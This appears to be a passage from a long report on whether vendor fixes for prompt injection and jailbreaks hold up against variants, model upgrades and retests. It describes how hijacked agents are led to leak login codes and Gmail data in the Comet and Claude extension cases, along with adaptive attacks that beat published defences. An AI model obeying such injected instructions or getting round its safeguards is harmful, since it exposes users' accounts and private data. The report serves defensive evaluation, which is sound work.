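If blocking one payload usually blocked its variants too, vendors could close a report when the reported attack stopped working, and few people would ask for more. Supporters of the four views disagree partly because they have different expectations about whether a fix will also stop variants. Researchers have studied this by retesting products after a fix and by attacking published defences in controlled experiments.

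### Comet, July and August 2025

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can summarise a page and act on other websites for the user. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, describes an attack that needed only a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, instructions hidden in the comment made the assistant look up the user's email address, request a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their Gmail and post both in a reply. The attacker could then take over the account.

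Brave reported the vulnerability on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity put in a first fix two days later. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete, so Brave sent more details. After another test on 13 August, Brave concluded that Perplexity appeared to have patched it. Brave published the attack on 20 August, tested further, and then added an update saying that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here". Brave reported the problem again.

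Chaikin and Sahib don't give the number of attempts or say whether they changed the payload between tests. The August test may have covered too few variants, or the attack may have failed by chance. Brave published the weakness a week after a test seemed to show that the fix worked, so attackers could read about it while it was only partly fixed.

### Claude's Chrome extension, April to July 2026

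A fix can also miss variants when the flaw is in ordinary code. Anthropic's Chrome extension lets its Claude model read pages and click in the user's browser. The browser security firm LayerX found that any other extension could send Claude instructions, because Anthropic's extension accepted messages from anything running on claude.ai without checking which program sent them.

LayerX reported this on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that somebody had already reported the issue and that an upcoming release would contain a fix that "removes the affected message handler". The release on 6 May kept the handler and instead added approval steps for sensitive actions. LayerX bypassed those steps by using the "Act without asking" mode, which a rogue extension could start even if the user had never chosen it. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other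 plugin to hijack victims’*, Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so other extensions could no longer write their own instructions for Claude. But Manifold Security, another security firm, found that an extension could still start any of the nine by simulating a mouse click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. In the default mode the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs without approval. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) relays the point that Anthropic had limited the requests callers could make without restricting who could make them.

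Manifold reported the simulated click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because an earlier one, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying problem. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* says that the code was unchanged in the 7 July release, eight versions later. The Hacker News unpacked that release and found the same. It also reports that Anthropic's internal entry for the underlying problem had been marked resolved before 9 June, and that outsiders can't tell whether this meant a fix was coming or Anthropic had decided to accept the risk.

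According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic gave a more general answer, that no current defence is completely foolproof. The article describes the flaw as hidden text on web pages, which isn't what LayerX reported. The answer would be fair for a model that obeys hidden instructions, but here a developer can identify the missing check and add it. Manifold says that rejecting simulated clicks takes one line of code.

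The May changes permanently stopped a large family of variants. Because the extension accepts only nine tasks, an attacker gains nothing by rewording a request for any other task. The fix was incomplete because Anthropic restricted what the messages could contain but did not check who sent them.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

These cases can't show how often fixes miss variants, because successful retests are rarely published. Controlled experiments are better evidence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose search programs that needed little computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose the method most likely to beat each defence,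 gave it plenty of computing power and let it revise its payloads after each failure. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
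| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Secret checks that the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel beaten in every case, MELON in 95% |

The same defences had looked strong against fixed attacks. On a standard benchmark, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. An attacker who had read how MELON works succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% without that knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

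People did even better than automated search in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively beat the defences every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The contestants' result is less alarming than it sounds, because it means only that at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

The experiment measured whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, not the resources needed to do so. Nasr and colleagues say that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed. But the defences in the table are more elaborate versions of what vendors typically do after a report: add a sentence to the system prompt, adjust a filter or train on the new example. The usual retest, replaying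 the reported payload, is narrower than the fixed lists of attacks that made these defences look sound.

### Later tests with stronger attackers

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the same defences on two small models. On one model, the success rate of the best fixed attack averaged 21.7% across the defences, and that of the best adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. On the other model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks still succeeded more often, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier experiment. Some of the gap may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

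In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when only the attacker improves. They built 100 scenarios in which an assistant is working on one task and an attacker injects text to make it do something unrelated. Groups of AI agents searched for text that worked, with at most 320 tries per scenario.

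Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on either of two older Gemini models and had 150 tries. When the attackers ran on Argon itself, it resisted in 87, and in 66 with the full 320 tries. The other six models, three older Gemini models and three with openly available weights, resisted in ten or fewer.

Argon did not change between those results. A tester with the weaker attackers would have seen no successes in 100 scenarios and calculated an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, which would have been correct for those attackers. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A vendor can therefore retest a fix properly and see it fail a few months later because attackers have better tools.

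The scenarios made attacks easier than they would be against real products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around Gemini and chose mostly harmless goals, such as logging somebody's blood pressure, which give a model less reason to be suspicious. In a smaller test, they left the outer defences on and used an existing benchmark with malicious goals. With 25 tries per scenario, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 99 of 100 in the main test. Fewer tries and a different attacking model explain some of that difference, so it doesn't measure how much protection the outer defences add.

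An attack that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to ignore injected instructions, tried a published adaptive attack against its own defence. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had no partial success to build on and couldn't improve. The paper doesn't count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A vendor who reports that its testers found no variants should show that the same testers, with the same budget, could beat the old version.

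### What a defender can learn from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that training on a reported jailbreak can still help block others like it, at least when attackers don't react to the fix. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model then wrote many imitations of each example, and the team trained a filter on the imitations along with ordinary, harmless requests.

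The filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same form, and by more than 15 for unseen forms of each strategy. An attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work less than 0.25% of the time in the same form and less than 4% in unseen forms. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues also tried filtering by text patterns, a more flexible version of a list of banned phrases. After one example, this method did well on attacks of the same form but lost much more of its effect on unseen forms.

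This is a good result from six examples, though 4% is still a lot when an attacker can keep trying. The unseen forms were also set in advance, so nobody wrote them to beat the new filter. The method works only if the vendor notices the first successful attack, which is easier when someone reports it. The models tested were from 2024, and the best was GPT-4o.

More recent work tries to make the training examples more varied. He and colleagues argue that an automated attacker rewarded only for success will find one trick and repeat it, so training on a thousand more of its examples may add nothing new. They gave their attacker an extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks didn't cover, then trained the two small models on the results. Afterwards, six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. These figures come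 from the defence's own inventors and need an outside test, because most of the near-zero figures that Nasr and colleagues overturned also came from the inventors of the defences concerned.

### OpenAI's programme for Atlas

OpenAI now routinely does this kind of training for its Atlas browser, and describes the process in its December 2025 post comparing prompt injection with scams.

1. OpenAI trains a language model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeds. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, see what the agent would do and why, and revise the draft several times.

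2. The attacker finds a new class of attack. Some of its strategies had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's own tests with human attackers, and they could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. Staff also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards around it.

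4. OpenAI releases the retrained agent to all Atlas users, and the search continues.

In the simulator, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. OpenAI expects this access to keep its attacker ahead of outside attackers, and Kurakin and colleagues have since measured a similar effect on Gemini. When an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning, Argon resisted in 92% of scenarios, down from 100%.

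In the post, OpenAI demonstrates one attack, the email that made the agent send a resignation letter, and says it has released the retrained agent to all users. It gives no attack success rate from before or after the update. It also doesn't say how many attacks it trained the agent on, what made them a class, or how the new agent performed on attacks of that class that were kept out of training. That last result would show whether the agent had learned to resist the class or only the examples it trained on. OpenAI must have been able to measure it, since it had both the attacker and the old agent.

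*GPT‑Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published the following July, reports results from a later programme of the same kind, though it doesn't mention Atlas. GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. It beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, compared with 13% for human attackers. The paper explains that OpenAI went to the expense because collections of attacks from people or from production are small, so a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

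One result comes close to measuring how far OpenAI has closed a whole class of flaws. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of direct prompt injection, an attack that the user types in. Success rates for this kind of attack reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but are below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capability and no rise in needless refusals.

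GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it should do well against them, although the test scenarios were new to it. For instructions hidden in web pages and developer tools, which are closer to the doctored CV, OpenAI says only that its latest model scores above 97% on several of its benchmarks. Måløy reproduced his Copilot for Word attack on GPT-5.6 on 15 July, the day OpenAI published these figures. His success with one product is consistent with a low average success rate for attacks, but it shows that a customer can't take that average to mean that variants no longer work.

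### Effort as a measure

Another way to compare defences is to let experts attack however they like and record how much effort they need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this with safeguards against misuse. The effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart, though the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

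If the weaker model took an expert one hour, the stronger one would take a full working week. Many people who want to misuse a chatbot would give up well before that. The measure also covers variants, because the experts aren't limited to a reported payload. It can't show that a particular fix caused the difference, though, because the two models may have differed in many ways.

Expert hours may also become a poorer guide as attackers automate the work. The agents in Google DeepMind's experiment ran 16 at a time and shared notes on what had worked. If an attack takes 40 times as many tries but a program can make them overnight, the extra protection depends mostly on what the computing costs and whether the vendor notices.

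### Which fixes carry over to variants

He and colleagues attribute the older defences' failures to checking whether a piece of text looks like an attack. Attackers write the text, so they can reword it without changing what it does. They can't edit the user's request, so rewording helps them much less against an agent that checks whether its next action follows from that request. This probably explains some of He and colleagues' good results, although the model still has to make that judgement and can get it wrong.

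Ordinary code can enforce part of the same check. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to a user's email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit page. If Comet had blocked email access during summaries, the assistant couldn't have fetched the login code from Gmail, however the attacker worded the comment.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine configurations of defences, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in the application's code held. It inspected each answer before the user saw it and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work well when the developer knows in advance exactly what must not get out, which is true of a password but much less true of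 "anything confidential".

Structural controls in general don't yet justify the same confidence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have tested defences outside the model mostly against fixed attacks, as they once tested the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. ZombieAgent and the simulated clicks in Claude's extension are examples of adaptive attacks on structural controls. In both, the attacker switched from the blocked route to one that the control didn't cover.

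A vendor that has blocked a phrase should assume that most variants still work. A vendor that has trained its model on a wide range of attacks can say that variants succeed less often, provided it names the attacker and the number of tries, as in "our strongest automated attacker succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries". Any vendor can claim that rewording an attack no longer helps only where code blocks the harmful action, and only for the routes that the code covers.

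## Whether a fix survives a model update

Vendors replace the models in their products every few months, and a fix that stopped a payload on one model may do little on the next. The recruiter's vendor could block the doctored CV in August, pass every retest, and switch in September to a newer model that approves the same candidate. How likely this is depends mainly on which part of the product contains the fix.

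### How fixes lapse

Engineers often choose the wording of a system-prompt rule by trial and error, keeping the sentence that the current model follows most reliably. The next model may give that sentence more or less weight. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to files that its coding product read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that it removed this reminder after finding no remaining measurable security benefit on any model in that product. A vendor that doesn't measure whether its rules still help may keep relying on one that no longer works.

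A fix made in a system prompt protects only the products that use that prompt. Opus 4.8 handled some conversations about self-harm worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic reduced the problem by editing the system prompt of its chat site. Developers who connect to the model directly don't get that prompt, and Anthropic encouraged them to add comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that OpenAI moved into the prompt. OpenAI had trained earlier models on a single policy about when to ask the user before acting on a computer. GPT-5.4 instead receives the policy in its prompt, so OpenAI can correct it quickly and developers can adjust part of it. A fix that relies on the model asking for confirmation may therefore work in ChatGPT but be missing from another company's product built on the same model.

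A classifier that filters output may miss a harmful answer from a newer model if the wording is unlike any of its training examples. Anthropic also uses probes, small detectors that read the model's internal calculations instead of its text. A new model computes different numbers from the same CV, so the vendor has to train and test the probe again. Anthropic's safeguards help some models much more than others. In browser tests with extended reasoning on, they cut the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, but only from 50.7% to 23.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

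Safety training can fade because later training changes the same weights. Suppose a vendor trains its model to ignore instructions in CVs, then spends a month training it to be more helpful with long documents. The second round doesn't reinforce the first and may even work against it, since a helpful assistant often should follow a checklist the user has put in a file. Qi and colleagues demonstrated the general problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which found that training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. The models they tested are long out of date, but a customer who fine-tunes a current model on its own documents should still check for the same effect.

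A new version can also bring new tools, which attackers can exploit. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded when it controlled a screen, while all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A vendor that had tested only the coding product would have known almost nothing about the risk when the model controlled a screen. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use, a context of up to a million tokens and a search function for finding tools. If the recruiter's vendor adopted all of these features, the hidden line in the CV could trigger actions that weren't possible when the vendor tested its fix. A longer context also lets the vendor load hundreds of CVs at once, so one candidate's hidden text could affect other candidates' scores.

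### Why structural controls mostly survive

A new model can't undo a structural control by behaving differently. If the recruiter's software lets the model write a score and nothing else, the September model can't send invitations either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such control. Once the model has read from a connected service such as email, it can open only stored copies of web pages, so it can't send private data to a live site through the browser. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions another, Microsoft's FIDES, which restricts where information can flow inside an agent.

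These controls stay in place until somebody relaxes them, and a better model gives the vendor a reason to do so. OpenAI says it may change the rule about stored pages as safety training becomes stronger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two other limits that the company "may revisit". At launch, the agent had no access to ChatGPT's memory, and its command-line terminal could download little besides images and certain datasets. If OpenAI lifts a limit because the model has become harder to fool, customers who were protected by code will again depend on the model's training.

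Checking a structural control after an update at least takes little work, because the developers can rerun the substitute script and review only the routes that the update added.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 under the same attacks

The clearest measured regression comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. Anthropic ran the new model and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, through the same tests. These are the attack success rates with extended reasoning on:

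| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen control, one attempt, no safeguards | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Screen control, one attempt, with safeguards | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Screen control, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Coding, one attempt, no safeguards | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding, one attempt, with safeguards | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Coding, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 60.0% | 57.5% |
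| Browser, share of attempts, no safeguards | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Browser, share of attempts, with safeguards | 4.2% | 0.5% |

When the models controlled a screen, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against the older Opus 4.7. There were only 14 scenarios, but the attacker eventually succeeded in seven of them against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 4.7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A vendor that allowed at most 1% of single attempts to succeed would have passed Opus 4.7 and failed Opus 4.8. In coding, the success rate for single attempts tripled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but an attacker with 200 attempts did about equally well against both.

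Anthropic acknowledges the regression and explains that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, which it says is a better balance between robustness and false alarms. This could plausibly explain the regression as well as justify it, because a model trained to be less suspicious will probably let more attacks through. However, the card's section on prompt injection gives no figure for false alarms, so customers can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

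With safeguards on, the newer model was still about eight times as vulnerable as the older one in screen control and nearly five times as vulnerable in coding. This makes it harder to accept the claim in the card's summary that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. The claim does hold for the browser, where Opus 4.8 did better anyway.

The browser figures may overstate Opus 4.8's robustness, because the testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. This bias is common, since testers can only develop attacks against models that already exist. The Decoder noted a similar bias in an earlier comparison of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, where some test cases targeted known weaknesses of Opus 4.6 and skewed the comparison against it. The Opus 4.8 card describes a week-long contest that avoided this problem by having people attack several models directly without knowing which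 was which. In that contest, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Sonnet 4.6.

### Mixed results at OpenAI

OpenAI's system cards contain smaller regressions, often alongside an improvement. The GPT-5.4 card gives robustness scores, where 1 is perfect, for attacks through connectors such as email and through function calls (the model's requests to other software). Across GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking, the connector score rose from 0.781 to 0.979 and then 0.998, while the function-call score fell from 1.000 to 0.996 and then 0.978. OpenAI calls the last drop a slight regression and doesn't explain it. The failure rate rose from 0.4% to 2.2%, so a customer whose product relies on function calls got a model that failed this test more than five times as often. Both tests use the same pool of attacks that OpenAI used for training, so they don't measure how the models would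 handle new ones.

ChatGPT's agent had a similar mixture of gains and losses when it succeeded Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, in July 2025. According to OpenAI, the new agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of test cases, up from 89% for the Operator version built on the o3 model. But it resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data and leak it, down from 75%. OpenAI also warned that a successful injection could do more harm than before because the agent could use more tools at once.

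Scores for two models with the same version number can change in opposite directions. OpenAI tested two GPT-5.2 models on difficult requests for forbidden content, which are not attacks in the sense used here but test the same kind of training. On hateful content, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.923, up from its predecessor's 0.824, while GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.802, down from its predecessor's 0.897. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI attributed some errors to the automated grader but accepted that the rest looked like a real regression on requests for help with illicit acts.

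OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse against jailbreaks than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI calls this result "directional rather than definitive", because it is still changing the test and expects scores to vary more when the attacker has a large budget. That caution is fair, but customers had to decide whether to upgrade without firmer evidence.

For its tests of forbidden content, the same card uses an exact McNemar test, which is a better way to tell a real regression from noise. The tester gives both versions the same prompts, ignores those on which they did equally well, and checks whether the rest split evenly between the two versions. Suppose 300 variants of the doctored CV go to both models, and 12 fool only the new one while two fool only the old one. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of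 the time, so the regression is probably real. The overall rates would differ by only about three percentage points, which could easily look like noise.

### Upgrades that lowered the attack rate

A model upgrade can also prevent more attacks than any patch. According to Anthropic, Opus 5, which followed Opus 4.8 in July, cut the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards from 31.5% to 3.70% with extended reasoning. OpenAI's score for connector attacks rose from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant, so failures fell from 44% to under 1%. The next two Instant models stayed at about the same level. In Google DeepMind's experiment with attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon also resisted far more often than the older Gemini models.

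A vendor can reasonably ship a model upgrade as a fix, since the upgrade may also stop unreported variants of the attack and it reaches every user of a hosted product at once. But the vendor may not have chosen the new model with the reported flaw in mind, so it still has to test the reported payload on that model.

Newer models aren't reliably more robust. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.8 then did worse on most of the tests, and Opus 5 did better again. On the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against the later Mythos 5. These two figures come from different system cards, but the test appears to be the same because both cards give identical results for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly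 easier to manipulate through prefill, in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's answer.

Some model upgrades barely change how often attacks succeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol, so a customer who moved to a cheaper one may have become more vulnerable. Resistance also depends on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded when the user typed them in, but more did when they came through tools and outside content.

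### Retired and pinned models

Customers can't keep a tested model indefinitely, even if they are satisfied with it. Providers retire old models because running them takes hardware, and anyone still using one has to move to a replacement by a set date. In October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire GPT-5.5, three months after Microsoft had used an upgrade to that model as its second mitigation for Copilot for Word.

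Developers who build on a provider's model can often pin a version, meaning their software requests a particular dated release instead of whichever one is current. Pinning prevents the weights from changing without notice, but the provider may still change the filters around the model, and the pinned version stops being available when the provider retires it. A developer who stayed on Opus 4.8 to protect one tested fix would also have missed the much lower browser attack rate of Opus 5.

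The best use of pinning is to gain time to compare the old and new models. While both are available, the developer can run the stored payloads on each under the same conditions. It can also go back to the old model if the new one does badly, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. Once the provider retires the old model, the developer can compare the new one only with recorded results.

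People who use a finished product such as ChatGPT have less control over which model handles their request. OpenAI says that GPT-5 launched as several models behind a router, software that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit, and OpenAI kept retraining the router itself. The same CV could therefore go to different models on the same afternoon. A fix that OpenAI had tested only on the reasoning model might not protect someone who had reached their limit.

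Safety filters also change which model answers when they redirect a request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with this redirection behaved slightly worse on some alignment measures than Opus 5 alone, but judged the whole system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

Even a specific model name may not identify a fixed set of weights. OpenAI warns in its system cards that the figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found large differences in their answers to the same questions.

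### What a claim of "fixed" should name

A claim that rests on measurements should give the exact model version and variant, along with any other model that may answer through a router or fallback. It should also identify the system prompt, the classifiers, the tools and data sources the model can use, the date of the test, and the reasoning setting. Without safeguards, coding attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with extended reasoning and 17.44% without it, but in the browser the model resisted attacks better with extended reasoning off.

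A change to any of these should void the claim until somebody has retested. "Void" here means that nobody knows whether the fix still works, so the vendor should stop telling customers that it does. How much the vendor has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, variant, fallback or reasoning setting | The full retest, including variants and a new search for attacks |
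| Edited system prompt | The reported payload, the stored variants and the honest CVs |
| New or retrained classifier | The same, with particular attention to wrong refusals |
| New tool, data source or permission | The review of routes, and attacks aimed at the new tool |
| Relaxed structural control | The check of the property that the control enforced |
| No change, but the agreed expiry date has passed | The search for attacks, using current attack tools |

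Most of the work of rechecking old reports can run automatically, even if a vendor edits its prompts every week. If the model scores a CV in two seconds, 299 runs of the reported payload take about ten minutes, and the vendor can add them to the checks that every release has to pass. Searching for new attacks takes skilled people, so it makes sense to reserve it for new models, new tools and expiry dates.

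Existing rules about retesting serve other purposes and can be much looser. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 said that company policy required new tests for catastrophic risks only when a model was notably more capable, for example because it used four times as much effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic tested it voluntarily. Increased capability is a sensible reason to repeat those tests, but it is a poor guide to when fixes need retesting. Opus 4.8 was only moderately more capable than Opus 4.7, yet attacks succeeded far more often when it controlled a screen.

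The vendor should state claims about structural controls separately from test results, because they don't need to specify the model version if they name the property and the settings. For the doctored CV, the notice might read: "On 14 September 2026 the reported file succeeded in 0 of 299 runs on the model version, system prompt and filter listed below. This result lapses on 14 March 2027, or sooner if we change any of these. Separately, the software can't send email while it reads a CV, whichever model we use. We will check that again whenever we add a tool."

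## Who can confirm a fix made on the vendor's servers

Customers have to take the vendor's word for a fix made on its servers, because nobody outside the company can see which model, system prompt and filter are running. Someone who retests a hosted chatbot can judge the fix only by the chatbot's answers. When a product runs on the customer's own machine, outsiders can check the fix themselves, as The Hacker News did when it unpacked Anthropic's Chrome extension and found the faulty code unchanged.

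Those answers can disprove a fix much more easily than they can confirm one. If the reported attack works after the fix has reached everyone, the vendor hasn't stopped it. If the attack fails, the reporter still has to rule out several other explanations.

### Why an attack might fail without a fix

The person who reported the doctored CV might submit it again and find that the model no longer approves the candidate, but a different model may have read the file. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers changes made a month later. *Deployment safety*, the company's list of such documents, includes an October update to two GPT-6 models. The reasoning setting also matters. OpenAI explains in the August document that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that covers most use, so a reporter who retests at a higher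 setting isn't repeating the vendor's test.

The attack may also have failed by chance. If a payload used to work 15% of the time, a single try has an 85% chance of failing even if nothing has been fixed.

The vendor may instead have restricted the reporter's account without fixing the flaw. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the company may move an account that looks like a cyber risk to stricter blocking, or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

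These measures target dangerous misuse, so they may never affect someone who tests CVs. But a person who reports a jailbreak for hacking and then runs it 299 times, as a careful retest may require, looks like an attacker. The system may start refusing the prompt from their account while it still works for everyone else. To check for this, the reporter and a colleague with an unflagged account can send the same harmless security questions. If only the reporter gets refusals, the vendor has probably restricted the reporter's account.

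### Tenable and the fix for 1% of users

In April 2025 the security firm Tenable reported that a link to ChatGPT's own site could contain a prompt, which the page submitted as soon as someone clicked the link. The victim didn't have to ask ChatGPT to read a malicious page. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) includes an unusually detailed timeline of the repair.

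Tenable sent the report on 15 April. By 22 April OpenAI had released a fix to 1% of users, and on 30 April it told Tenable that everyone had it. Vendors often release changes this way so that a mistake affects few people, but it makes retesting confusing. If OpenAI chose the 1% at random, a tester with one account had a 99% chance of still using the old version while only 1% of users had the fix. The tester would have needed 299 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one had the fix.

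On 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. Tenable could treat this as a failed fix only because OpenAI had told it that the release was complete. A week and a half earlier, the same result would have been almost no evidence of whether the fix worked.

OpenAI asked for more details and then, on 8 May, for ideas on how to fix the problem. Tenable sent suggestions, asked twice for an update, and said it would publish on 14 July. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved its handling of links and added protection against automatic submission. The protection relies on a browser header that shows whether a request came from another site. Tenable lists no retest after that date, although anyone with a browser could have checked whether clicking a link still submitted its text.

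Partial releases are harder to interpret when the attack itself is unreliable. Suppose the recruiter's vendor sends a perfect fix to 1% of its 100,000 accounts, and a reporter then sees the doctored CV fail 30 times in a row. All 1,000 accounts with the fix would produce that result. An attack that works 15% of the time fails 30 times in a row in 0.76% of cases, so about 755 of the other 99,000 accounts would produce it too. The reporter would therefore have a 43% chance of still being on the old version. The vendor could remove most of this uncertainty by telling the reporter which version their account had.

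### Testing with the vendor's cooperation

The UK AI Security Institute has had far better access than Tenable. It began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

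The institute was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI gave its staff:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't released, with configurations made specially for the tests
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors, the models that check conversations for harmful content
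- tests with selected safeguards switched off, so that they could examine one part at a time
- accounts that OpenAI's system wouldn't ban

This access resolves most of the doubts that an outside reporter has. The institute could know which configuration it was attacking because OpenAI had prepared it. It could tell from the monitor's reasoning whether a filter had recognised an attack or had missed it and the model had refused instead. OpenAI had switched off account bans, so the institute could rule them out when an attack stopped working. The remaining doubt was whether an attack had failed by chance, which the institute could address with more runs.

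The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. In one group of cases, harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. An outsider would have seen the same harmful answer whether the filter had misclassified the text or never received it, but the two faults need different repairs.

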